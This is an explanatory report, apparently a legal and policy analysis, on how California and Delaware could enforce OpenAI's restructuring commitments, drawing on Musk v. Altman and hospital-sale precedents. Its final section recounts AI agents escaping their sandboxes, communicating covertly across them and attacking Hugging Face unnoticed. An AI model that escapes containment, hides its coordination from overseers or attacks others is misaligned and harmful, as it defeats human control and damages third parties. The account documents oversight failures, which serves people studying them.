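Other attorneys general have raised different concerns about the offering. On May 12, 2026, four weeks before OpenAI announced its filing, Austin Knudsen of Montana and nine others asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's filings when it went public, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about reported ties between Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. They wrote that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock because pooled investment funds would include it. They wanted conflicts of interest, material relationships and executives' transactions disclosed publicly. In June, a separate group of 42 attorneys general began a consumer-protection investigation, according to Stan's *42 state AGs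 probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's account of the letter does not mention the Foundation's shares, but the SEC's review could help outsiders understand them. A company selling stock has to tell buyers who elects its directors and what could change that, and it faces legal claims if it misleads them. The published S-1 should therefore explain the Class N rights in more detail than OpenAI has so far. The SEC reviews whether such a description is adequate, but the Foundation's board and the two attorneys general would still decide whether the Foundation should keep the rights.

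## What can an attorney general do if a promise is broken?

If OpenAI breaks a promise to the states, it faces no automatic penalty. Neither attorney general can order it to comply, so they have to persuade a judge to act. California's attorney general can sue to enforce the memorandum, argue that OpenAI obtained it with false information, or sue the Foundation's directors under charity law. Delaware's attorney general can also sue the directors and, in an extreme case, ask a court to revoke a corporation's certificate of incorporation.

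### A suit on the California memorandum

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a claim for breach would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state would have to prove that the memorandum is a contract, that the state kept its own promises, and that the Foundation did not. The first two should be easy to prove. Both parties signed, and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for the Foundation's promises.

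Damages for breach of contract compensate a party for its losses, and the state loses no money if, for example, OpenAI skips its annual report. California would therefore ask for specific performance, a court order to do what was promised. The state's Civil Code bars such an order when an agreement is too uncertain to show exactly what act it requires. A judge could order 21 days' notice, a second nonprofit-only director or a public report, but could hardly order OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" for teenagers.

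The company did not sign, so a judge's order would be against the Foundation, which would have to use its power over the company's directors. The judge could punish the Foundation for ignoring the order. The overlap between the boards helps the state, because most of the Foundation directors who had to obey would also sit on the company's board. The missing signature would matter more if the Foundation had given up its Class N shares, because it could then no longer make the company do anything, and a judge would be unlikely to order it to.

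California could bring a broader claim under paragraph 5 of the memorandum, in which the Foundation agreed that its directors "shall" support the mission and act with loyalty and care. The state could present a breach of those duties as a breach of contract, which would avoid an argument over which court may hear the case. But the paragraph defines the duties by Delaware law, which gives directors a lot of latitude.

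### If OpenAI gave the state false information

If OpenAI gave Bonta's office false information during the review, he could argue that his promise not to object does not bind him, and he would not have to prove that anyone lied. To win damages for fraud, he would have to prove that OpenAI knew the information was false or did not care whether it was true.

To treat a broken promise as fraud, the state would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it, which usually requires private documents. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent Elon Musk's lawsuit to trial, contains an example from 2017. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in his personal files that he could not say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". No comparable document about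 the 2025 commitments has become public.

Winning on this ground would only restore California's right to object to a deal that has already closed. The state would then have to bring the charity-law claim it held back in 2025 and ask a judge to change the result. Undoing the recapitalization would mean replacing shareholders' ordinary stock with capped interests, including stock bought in March 2026 at a price based on uncapped returns. It would also hurt the Foundation, because much of the value of its stake depends on the company's ability to keep raising money.

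A judge would probably prefer a smaller correction. Suppose OpenAI had misled the state about the value of the warrant and the judge decided that the Foundation should own 25% of the company instead of 22.3%. The company could issue the Foundation new shares equal to 3.6% of the existing total. The other stockholders would then own smaller percentages of the company, but nobody would have to return any money. California would need to make the company a defendant to get this remedy, since only the company can issue its shares.

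### A charity-law suit against the Foundation's directors

The attorneys general can also sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission. They had this power before the recapitalization, and it does not depend on the wording of any promise. In California it comes from the law on supervising charities, which also lets the attorney general investigate a charity and demand its records. The attorney general could ask a judge to block a decision, reverse a transaction, remove directors or make them repay losses.

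Not for Private Gain argued in 2025 that an attorney general could intervene if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. The state would have to prove that the reasons were commercial. A bad outcome would not be enough, because courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that judges should no more second-guess the apparently valid decisions of a charity's directors than those of a business's directors.

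The independence that the states demanded for the SSC makes its decisions harder to challenge in court. Kolter and Christiano have no duty to stockholders, so a judge would see little reason to suspect their motives. If they reviewed a model for two weeks and approved it, a state that disagreed would probably lose, even if it had better experts. The state would have a stronger case if the SSC had never reviewed the model, or if managers had withheld test results from the committee.

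The presumption weakens when most of the people making a decision have a conflict of interest. Directors may then have to prove that the deal was fair. Suppose the Foundation's board exchanged its Class N shares for additional ordinary stock before a public offering. Nine of the eleven directors would be on both sides, and any who owned stock in the company might gain personally. An attorney general should find that exchange much easier to challenge than the release of a model.

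OpenAI could still dispute California's right to bring this kind of suit. The Foundation consented to the San Francisco court only for disputes "arising under" the memorandum, so its lawyers could argue again that Delaware's law and courts should govern a Delaware charity's internal affairs. The Foundation's admission that it holds charitable assets in California would help the state. So would OpenAI's argument in Musk's case that he was trying to "usurp" the regulatory authority of California and Delaware over the recapitalization, which Swift (2025) reported in November 2025 in *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. After making that argument, OpenAI would look inconsistent if it denied California's authority in a suit brought by the state.

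### What Delaware can do

Delaware's attorney general has clearer standing, which the Delaware Department of Justice bases on her role as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, for example, an earlier attorney general, Charles Oberly, sued the directors of a family's charitable foundation. Such a case goes to the Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without a jury. Anyone who joins the board of a Delaware corporation consents to being sued there over their conduct as a director, so OpenAI's directors could be sued there even if they live in California.

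No public document settles whether the Delaware statement is a contract. If it is, Jennings could ask the Court of Chancery to order OpenAI to keep its promises (specific performance), as California's attorney general could in a San Francisco court. If she could show only that she had relied on those promises, the court might limit the remedy to what fairness required. Her safest course would be to sue the directors, using the statement as evidence, and add the contract claim as a second ground.

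The statement would matter even if it were not a contract. According to Obsolete, both attorneys general made clear that their decision not to object relied on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and that they could go to court in a dispute. A serious breach would therefore let Jennings object, but like California, she would have difficulty changing a completed deal.

Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's certificate of incorporation for abusing or misusing its corporate powers, under Section 284 of the state's corporation law. This power applies to every Delaware corporation, so it covers the company as well as the Foundation, and the company could not object that it had signed nothing. But the state would need to show serious abuse, and one missed report or late notice would be far from enough.

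If the court revoked the company's certificate, a receiver would have to sell the business and pay its creditors before the stockholders received anything. The Foundation would get its share of what was left but lose its control over OpenAI's models, which might pass to a buyer with no charitable mission. Because revocation would hurt the charity so badly, the threat of it is not very credible, and a judge would almost certainly look for a milder remedy first.

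### Who else can sue

Members of the public cannot enforce either agreement. Although Bonta signed the memorandum "on behalf of the People", it applies only to its two parties, and courts rarely let individual citizens enforce a contract that a government made for the general public. Other people can bring related claims, though each has limits.

| Who | What they could try to enforce | Main obstacle |
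|---|---|---|
| A person authorized by California's attorney general | The charity's purpose, in the state's name | The attorney general can refuse |
| A director of the Foundation | The charity's purpose | Means suing fellow directors |
| A donor | Conditions attached to the donor's own gift | Must prove the conditions and sue in time |
| Stockholders of the company | The balance its directors must strike between the mission and other interests | Must own at least 2% of the stock while the company is private |

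Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets the 2% threshold for stockholders. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion. The Foundation, Microsoft and very large investors such as SoftBank could each reach it alone, but smaller holders would have to combine their holdings, which the law allows. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million in stock, whichever is less.

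After a public offering, an advocacy group could therefore qualify to sue by buying $2 million of stock. It might need even less to enforce the mission-only rule. Section 367 restricts suits over the balancing of interests, and the mission-only rule forbids balancing on safety, so a stockholder could argue that the threshold does not apply. No court has decided this for OpenAI. But most stockholders who sue will want a higher return, and they may complain that the directors favored the mission too much.

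### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit is the only test so far of whether a private person can enforce OpenAI's charitable promises. He gave OpenAI about $38 million and sued in August 2024. He mainly claimed that his gifts created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he intended, and that OpenAI breached the trust by becoming a closed-source, for-profit business. He also claimed that OpenAI's leaders had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped.

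In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to halt the conversion while his case went on. She called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the plan if there was a trust. The plan at that time would still have removed the nonprofit from control.

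OpenAI then argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 that was roughly the law in California, where only the attorney general could sue. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court allowed people with a special interest in a charity, such as its trustees, to sue as well, and found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". In a 2005 case, a court let a donor who had paid for a professorship at UCLA sue over conditions that it said the university had not met.

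Gonzalez Rogers followed these cases in January 2026 and ruled that Musk could sue as a donor, even though much of his money had passed through intermediaries. She wrote that a contrary rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

The reasoning in *Holt* may matter more for OpenAI's future than the ruling on donors. The court was worried about harassing lawsuits from the public, but not about suits by the few people who run a charity. By that reasoning, Kolter or Christiano could probably sue without waiting for either state's attorney general if the rest of the Foundation's board abandoned the mission. A director would also know far more about the breach than a donor.

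The trial lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the Foundation, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given his money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he learned of the breach, or learned it was complete, only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, the Daily Journal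 reported.

So nobody decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable promise. The verdict also interrupted a hearing on remedies, leaving open whether a court would unwind the recapitalization. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested he would have difficulty, according to Fortune (2026).

The verdict does little to protect OpenAI from the states. Neither attorney general was a party to the case, and California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, compared with three years for Musk. California could challenge the 2019 restructuring until 2029 and the 2025 recapitalization until October 2035.

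### Whether a state would choose to sue

Nobody can compel an attorney general to act on a breach. California can also keep private parties from acting in its name. Before the trial, Musk asked Bonta for relator status, which lets a private person sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI told the federal court in April 2025, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), that Bonta had refused. According to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Bonta's office said that Musk had not shown that the public would benefit, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, since he had led a $97 billion bid for control two months earlier. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same.

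That refusal was reasonable, because a competitor is a poor representative of the public. But the same discretion would let an attorney general ignore a breach for bad reasons. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI is important to both states. OpenAI executives had privately suggested that the company might leave California if the recapitalization failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Obsolete cites. Altman later said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

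California's budget gives it another reason to be careful. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in November despite this financial interest. His unfair-competition and public-nuisance claims apply to the company directly, whether or not it signed the memorandum.

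In Delaware, Jennings told the Financial Times in October 2025, two days after she let the deal through, that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". This did not commit her to suing, but it signaled to OpenAI's directors that she did not regard letting the deal through as the end of her involvement. Delaware also has a reason for restraint, because it depends on companies choosing to incorporate there. The governor celebrated the deal by calling the state a place that would "always prioritize innovation".

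Voters in both states chose an attorney general on November 3, 2026, for terms that begin in January 2027. The California memorandum passes to whoever holds the office, as does Delaware's authority over the Foundation's directors. But a successor with less interest in OpenAI could weaken either agreement without ending it, by holding the required meetings, accepting OpenAI's answers and taking no action on a breach. The two attorneys general can act separately, so OpenAI could safely ignore the commitments they share only if both lost interest.

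## How have attorney-general conditions held up in hospital sales?

No court has yet ruled on a breach of either OpenAI agreement, but attorneys general have attached conditions to nonprofit hospital sales for decades, and judges have ruled on some of those conditions. The hospital promises concern emergency rooms and free care, but the bargain is similar. In both cases, a charity transfers a valuable business to new owners, and a state official allows the deal in return for promises about how they will run it.

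### How the reviews work

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, studied 14 hospital conversions in *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997) and found that in most states the attorney general's power over these conversions came from common law and nonprofit corporation law. About 20 states give the attorney general or another regulator a specific power to intervene in these sales, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

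California is one of the 20. A nonprofit there needs the attorney general's consent, which can come with conditions, to sell a hospital to a private buyer. Owners can later ask for changes, but the attorney general can refuse, and did so when some hospitals asked to provide less free care because the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had reduced the need for it. This statute does not cover OpenAI, so Bonta had to negotiate a contract.

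North Carolina's review looks more like OpenAI's. A charity there must give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it sells most of its property, and the attorney general can extend that by another 30 days. An attorney general who is satisfied issues a letter of nonobjection, much like the statement Jennings issued in Delaware.

### Verity Health: conditions lost in bankruptcy

In 2015 California approved a restructuring of Daughters of Charity Health System, a nonprofit hospital group then renamed Verity. One condition required O'Connor Hospital in San Jose and St. Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy to stay open as acute care hospitals, with emergency services, for ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG tries to halt sale of 2 hospitals*. Anyone could check whether the hospitals were complying.

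Verity filed for bankruptcy on August 31, 2018. Santa Clara County bid $235 million for the two hospitals, the National Law Review reported. On December 27, in *In re Verity Health Sys. of Cal., Inc.* (2018), U.S. Bankruptcy Judge Ernest Robles let Verity sell them "free and clear" of the 2015 conditions.

The judge relied on Section 363(f)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt owner sell property free of someone else's interest in it if the law outside bankruptcy would allow that. In his view, California's attorney general had no authority over a county's purchase of a nonprofit hospital. The state lost because of this gap in its statute. Bankruptcy alone would not have freed the sale from the attorney general's conditions, because other sections of the code require a bankrupt charity to follow the same state rules on selling its assets as a solvent one.

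The same judge had found another gap in an earlier case, described in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Sale of a Nonoperating Hospital Doesn't Require State Approval*. He ruled that the attorney general had no say over the sale of a hospital that had already closed, because it was no longer a "health facility" under state law. The state's oversight, which was supposed to keep the hospital treating patients, therefore ended when it closed.

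Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, appealed the Verity ruling in January 2019 and asked Robles to put the sale on hold. Robles refused because Becerra had not identified "any specific statutory provision that establishes his authority to review the sale", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*. Bloomberg Law's *Verity Health Hospital Sale OK’d Despite California’s Appeal* (2019) reported that the purchase was going ahead by late February. The Bankruptcy Code protects a good-faith buyer from a later reversal unless a court has put the sale on hold, so the appeal could achieve little after that, and it does not appear to have restored the conditions.

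The damage to patients was probably small, since the buyer was a public body. The attorney general had clearer authority over Verity's sales to private companies, but the conditions could also deter a buyer. Strategic Global Management, which had agreed to buy other Verity hospitals, negotiated a right to withdraw if the attorney general sought conditions substantially different from those it had accepted, according to a ruling by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2020). The company never completed the purchase.

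In July 2020 Becerra approved the sale of another Verity hospital, St. Francis Medical Center near Los Angeles, to the for-profit chain Prime Healthcare, with 21 conditions. Verity challenged three of them, on charity care and community services, as too burdensome, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Verity gets OK to sell 384-bed bankrupt hospital to Prime Healthcare*. In August Robles overruled Becerra's objections and allowed a sale free of the obligations Becerra had asserted, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. Verity had also filed a motion accusing Becerra of abusing his discretion, but the two sides settled it, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion*. The dispute therefore gives little guidance on how strict a condition may be.

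### Mission Hospital: a dispute over wording

In 2019 Mission Health, a nonprofit in Asheville, North Carolina, sold its hospitals for $1.5 billion to HCA Healthcare, the country's largest hospital company. The money went to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust. HCA agreed that for ten years it "shall not discontinue the provision of" certain services at Mission Hospital, including cancer care, and emergency and trauma care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program" (Level II is a set of standards for treating serious injuries). After ten years, HCA may stop a service if it lacks the qualified staff to provide it.

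Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, required several changes to the deal but left this promise unchanged. He also negotiated his own right to enforce it, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). Dogwood has the first right to enforce it, but the attorney general can sue on Dogwood's behalf if it fails to act within 40 days of a notice from him.

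Stein sued on December 14, 2023, after his office received more than 500 complaints. He asked the court to make HCA restore emergency and cancer services to their pre-sale levels. Mission's own oncologists had seen 128 new patients in December 2022 and only 10 in December 2023. Nurses testified that intensive care nurses often had three patients each, although the trauma standards allow no more than two. HCA replied that the agreement was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", Jones reported in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*.

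Judge Julianna Earp ruled on the main arguments on July 27, 2026, in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026).

| Disputed point | HCA's position | The state's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall not discontinue" | Do not eliminate a service entirely | Keep services at least at the level before the sale | Ambiguous; goes to trial |
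| "Provision" | Supply the building, staff and equipment | Make the service available to patients | State's reading |
| Trauma care "generally consistent" with Level II | Occasional shortfalls are allowed | Staffing fell too low | Goes to trial |
| Ear, nose and throat surgery | Coverage was generally consistent | Coverage had gaps | HCA won; the state offered no evidence |
| Complex blood cancer care | The parties took it off the list | It is part of cancer care | Goes to trial |

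Both sides relied on the same August 2018 emails to explain "shall not discontinue". Ronald Paulus, Mission Health's chief executive, wrote in them that he had been trying to "keep services as they essentially are today". He then accepted a literal list of services because HCA would not agree to a general description.

Before the sale, Jennifer Harrod, one of the state's lawyers, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels, and added, "That's not what the APA says", meaning the purchase agreement. HCA argued that the state could not now claim that the agreement did require this. Earp left the question for trial, because the record did not show that Stein shared Harrod's view or that HCA had heard it. But she accepted that HCA could use this kind of defense, because the attorney general's power to enforce the agreement was "a right afforded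 by contract, not a governmental power".

In October 2026 HCA tried again to have the case thrown out, arguing that the attorney general has no power to enforce a deal between two private parties (Fowler, 2026, *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger*). State senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News, 2026, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority*). Jeff Jackson, who succeeded Stein as attorney general, answered in November that his office has that power (Price, 2026, *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls*).

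McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported that the July ruling did not set a trial date. The ten-year period ends in early 2029, so HCA has to wait only a little over two years before its duty weakens.

An independent monitor, Affiliated Monitors, has continued to check HCA's compliance. In July 2026 it reported two potential breaches during 2025, according to WHQR's *Judge allows NC attorney general’s lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026). One was the end of an industrial rehabilitation service and reduced access to others. The other was a federal finding that patients at Mission Hospital were in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding a hospital can receive.

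### What carries over to OpenAI

Nobody seems to have counted how often hospital buyers keep their promises. GAO's study comes closest, but it examined the terms of the 14 deals rather than what happened afterward. Lawsuits are better evidence of how conditions fail than of how often they fail, because nobody has a reason to sue a buyer that keeps its emergency room open as promised.

The trauma promise and the SSC's "effective approval right, consistent with current practice" have the same weakness, because both define a duty by how things stood at the time of the deal. North Carolina can at least compare HCA's conduct with a published manual, but there is no public equivalent for the SSC. If Bonta's office did not get the SSC's practice in writing, it could end up arguing over old emails, as Stein's office did.

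The OpenAI terms on notice and on who sits on both boards are as easy to check as Verity's duty to keep two emergency rooms open.

Every year Mission Hospital's chief executive signed a form attesting that the listed services "were continuously offered". The state used these forms to show what HCA thought it had promised. OpenAI's annual public report could serve the same purpose if it described specifically how the SSC and the two boards had worked, but general statements would be of little use in court.

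OpenAI has no independent monitor, and the two states rely mainly on meetings and on documents that OpenAI sends them. In the conversions that GAO studied, the boards of the new for-profits or joint ventures were responsible for checking that the hospitals kept the terms, so the buyers largely monitored themselves. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to that than to Mission's, because its two boards overlap heavily.

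Mission's monitor reports to Dogwood, not to the state. The monitor's project manager called this "a little unusual", Carolina Public Press reported, because in many states the attorney general or the health department enforces the conditions directly. A monitor cannot make anyone comply, but a state's lawyers could use its yearly findings as a starting point. The attorneys general could have asked OpenAI for similar monitoring.

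HCA's latest argument, about the right to sue, would not work well for the Foundation, because Bonta signed the memorandum himself. It would work better for the company, which did not sign, and in Delaware, where it is unclear whether OpenAI signed anything.

North Carolina has one power that California lacks. When Dogwood did not sue, Stein could enforce HCA's promise directly, whereas Bonta would have no stated right to enforce the SSC's contract if the Foundation failed to.

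Rhode Island backed its conditions with money when it approved a deal involving Prospect, a for-profit hospital owner. The attorney general required $27 million for hospital improvements, already in escrow (held by a third party), and a guarantee of about the same size for money the hospitals owed Medicare. State law also let him seek immediate court relief, which he did in late 2023, when the hospitals' bills more than 90 days overdue exceeded $24 million. The escrow did not keep the bills paid, but the state did not have to sue to get the escrowed money. The state later increased the fines for violations. OpenAI put up no money, and the memorandum sets no fines.

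A fixed term makes a promise easier for a buyer to accept, but it also gives the buyer a reason to delay. OpenAI cannot wait out the memorandum, which has no end date, but it could still persuade a later attorney general to release it from the memorandum. Mission's history shows that a state can give up its oversight. North Carolina let Mission merge with its Asheville competitor in 1995 on condition that the state supervise it, then ended the supervision in 2016. When HCA bought Mission three years later, the hospital system had little local competition.

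The Bankruptcy Code's protections for charitable assets would probably not apply if the company went bankrupt, because it is a for-profit corporation. A judge could let it sell its models to a buyer that had made no promises to the states. The Foundation would still control the company through its Class N shares, but the company would have no business left. The company could also ask the judge to let it abandon its contract with the SSC, as bankrupt companies often do with contracts they no longer want.

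OpenAI is far from bankruptcy, but only as long as investors keep covering its losses.

States may hesitate to enforce a costly condition against a struggling hospital because it could close and leave a town without an emergency room. That kind of risk is much smaller in OpenAI's case, at least for narrow orders. If a judge required the company to hold back one new model until the SSC had reviewed it, customers could keep using the older ones.

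## What happened in the first year, up to California's lawsuit?

By October 28, 2026, OpenAI had operated under the two agreements for a year. Two sets of critics assessed it as the anniversary approached. Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the assessment that Not For Private Gain published in early September. The *OpenAI Report Card* followed in October. Opponents of the restructuring wrote both, so when they accept that OpenAI kept a commitment, it very probably did, but their complaints need more checking.

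### The commitments after twelve months

Not For Private Gain rated 20 of the 21 numbered commitments in the California memorandum, leaving out the one to pay for the state's experts, which OpenAI is not known to have been called on to do. It rated five "compliant", eight "presumed compliant", three "potentially noncompliant", one partly compliant and one uncertain, and considered it too early to judge the other two. "Presumed" mostly meant that the group had seen no sign of a breach, often because OpenAI publishes nothing on the subject.

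The table regroups the twenty by what outsiders can check. It also includes Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board, which came after the assessment.

| Standing | Commitment (California paragraph) | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Headquarters in California (1) | OpenAI is still based in San Francisco |
| Met | Foundation alone appoints the company's directors (2) | Foundation still holds the Class N shares |
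| Met | Company and Foundation share one mission (3) | No public change since closing |
| Met | Company publishes the OpenAI Charter (4) | Still on OpenAI's website |
| Met | SSC can halt a release (11) | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays |
| Met | Second nonprofit-only director (14) | Christiano, though California's wording leaves room for dispute |
| In doubt | Mission-only rule (8) | The clause is in the certificate; the July attack raises doubts about practice |
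| In doubt | Measures to protect teenagers and others (12) | New protections, but also several state lawsuits |
| In doubt | Staff and resources for the Foundation (13) | No sign of staff for overseeing the company |
| In doubt | Independent majority on the company's board (15) | Depends on a test that the board has not published |
| In doubt | Annual public report (17) | None by early September 2026 |
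| Unverifiable | Directors' duties (5), charitable assets in California (6), Foundation's approval of six changes (7) | No sign of a breach |
| Unverifiable | SSC's approval right (9), chair's right to observe meetings (10) | Contract unpublished; Kolter remains chair |
| Unverifiable | Conflict policies and independent committees (16) | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
| Unverifiable | Meetings with the states (18), 21 days' notice (19), training (21) | Nothing public |

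Four of the six commitments in the first group only required OpenAI to keep things as they were. The other two, the second director and the power to halt a release, required someone to act, and they matter more.

Outsiders cannot verify the largest group of commitments, though the states are better placed than the critics to check several of them. Bonta's office knows whether OpenAI's executives came to their quarterly meetings and should have a copy of the SSC's contract, but it has said nothing publicly about either. For the commitment to give notice, the lack of news is mildly reassuring, because a merger or a new mission for the company would be hard to keep secret for long.

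The commitment on teenagers drew the most litigation. OpenAI has added protections for minors, but Florida's attorney general had sued by September, claiming they were inadequate. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that a bipartisan group of eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That answer would probably satisfy paragraph 12, which is vaguely worded, but perhaps not consumer-protection law.

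Paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires. The *OpenAI Report Card* therefore overstates the memorandum when it claims that the Foundation must staff and resource the SSC properly. If the Foundation never asked for safety staff, the company did not break its promise by sending none. The fault would then lie with the Foundation's directors, and a state would have to argue that they had neglected their duty to the mission.

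The review has better evidence on conflicts of interest. It cites a court filing and press reports that Sam Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest, about $1.7 billion, is in Helion Energy, a fusion company from which OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation. Paragraph 16 requires a conflict policy and an audit committee of only independent directors, but it does not forbid such holdings. A policy could allow Altman to keep his stakes if he stays out of decisions involving those companies. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the policy and the names of the committee's members.

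### How fast the Foundation is spending

The agreements set no minimum for the Foundation's grants, but its directors must use its assets for the mission. In March 2026 the Foundation announced that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain compared that with the Foundation's holding, worth nearly $200 billion, and with the 5% that American law requires private foundations to spend each year. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, but if it did, the Foundation would have to spend nearly $10 billion a year.

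The comparison is a little unfair, because almost all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in one unlisted company, and selling it would give the Foundation fewer votes to oppose the removal of a director. Still, $1 billion is only about half of one percent of that wealth. The group also pointed out that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the Foundation's directors share his view, a slow start is harder to defend.

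The critics called the Foundation's hires promising, among them the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on curing diseases. They were more suspicious of its role as a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses. If OpenAI's for-profit company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation relieved it of an expense, and stockholders gained from money that belongs to the mission. A state can raise this concern at its regular meetings with the Foundation's directors.

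### The first annual report

The company promised "fully public reports, at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. None existed when Not For Private Gain published its assessment. Reporters covering California's lawsuit, filed 19 days after the anniversary, did not mention one, but they were writing about a cyberattack and had little reason to.

"At least annually" most naturally means that the first report was due within a year of the recapitalization, by October 28, 2026. OpenAI could argue that a report by the end of the calendar year would be enough. A short delay would be a minor breach, and the only likely remedy would be an order to publish.

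The report's contents matter more than its date. Not For Private Gain asked for eight topics, mostly gaps in public knowledge about the SSC, the boards and the public offering. One topic was how the company told the SSC about safety incidents as staff discovered them, and what the SSC did. That question has since become urgent, but OpenAI now has a reason to answer it vaguely, because anything it writes about the Hugging Face attack could become evidence in the San Francisco court.

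### Did OpenAI drop "safely" from its mission?

The *OpenAI Report Card* charges that OpenAI "quietly removed" safety from its mission during the restructuring, citing a February 2026 Fortune article. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, rated the promise about the mission "compliant" and found no public change since the recapitalization closed. Both can be right because OpenAI states its mission in more than one place.

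The missing reference to safety was probably in the Foundation's federal tax returns, not in its certificate of incorporation, which fixes its purpose in law. American charities describe their mission in these returns every year and can reword the description without amending their certificate. Fortune counted six changes in nine years, which fits yearly returns much better than a legal certificate. The central phrase OpenAI has used since at least 2020, that AGI "benefits all of humanity", does not include "safely".

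If so, OpenAI changed only how it described its purpose. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum concerns the mission itself, so different wording in a tax return would not breach it. The mission-only rule, added to the company's certificate in October 2025, does far more for safety than the wording of a tax return could.

The critics still have a point about evidence. If a state sued the Foundation's directors for tolerating dangerous tests, the directors might reply that their mission concerns who benefits from AGI and leaves the testing methods to them. An older tax return that described the mission in terms of safety would help the state answer by showing how OpenAI itself had understood the mission. Even without that return, a court would probably read safety into "benefits all of humanity."

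### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tested the safety conditions much more severely. OpenAI was running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on experimental models in sandboxes, test environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

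| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Exchanged messages on an improvised internal message board | A team noticed agents from separate sandboxes communicating but did not grasp what it meant |
| June 27 | Continued suspicious activity | Responders linked it to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| July 4 | Crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board |
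| July 7 | Found another way to communicate at about this time | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face with more than 17,000 separate actions | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
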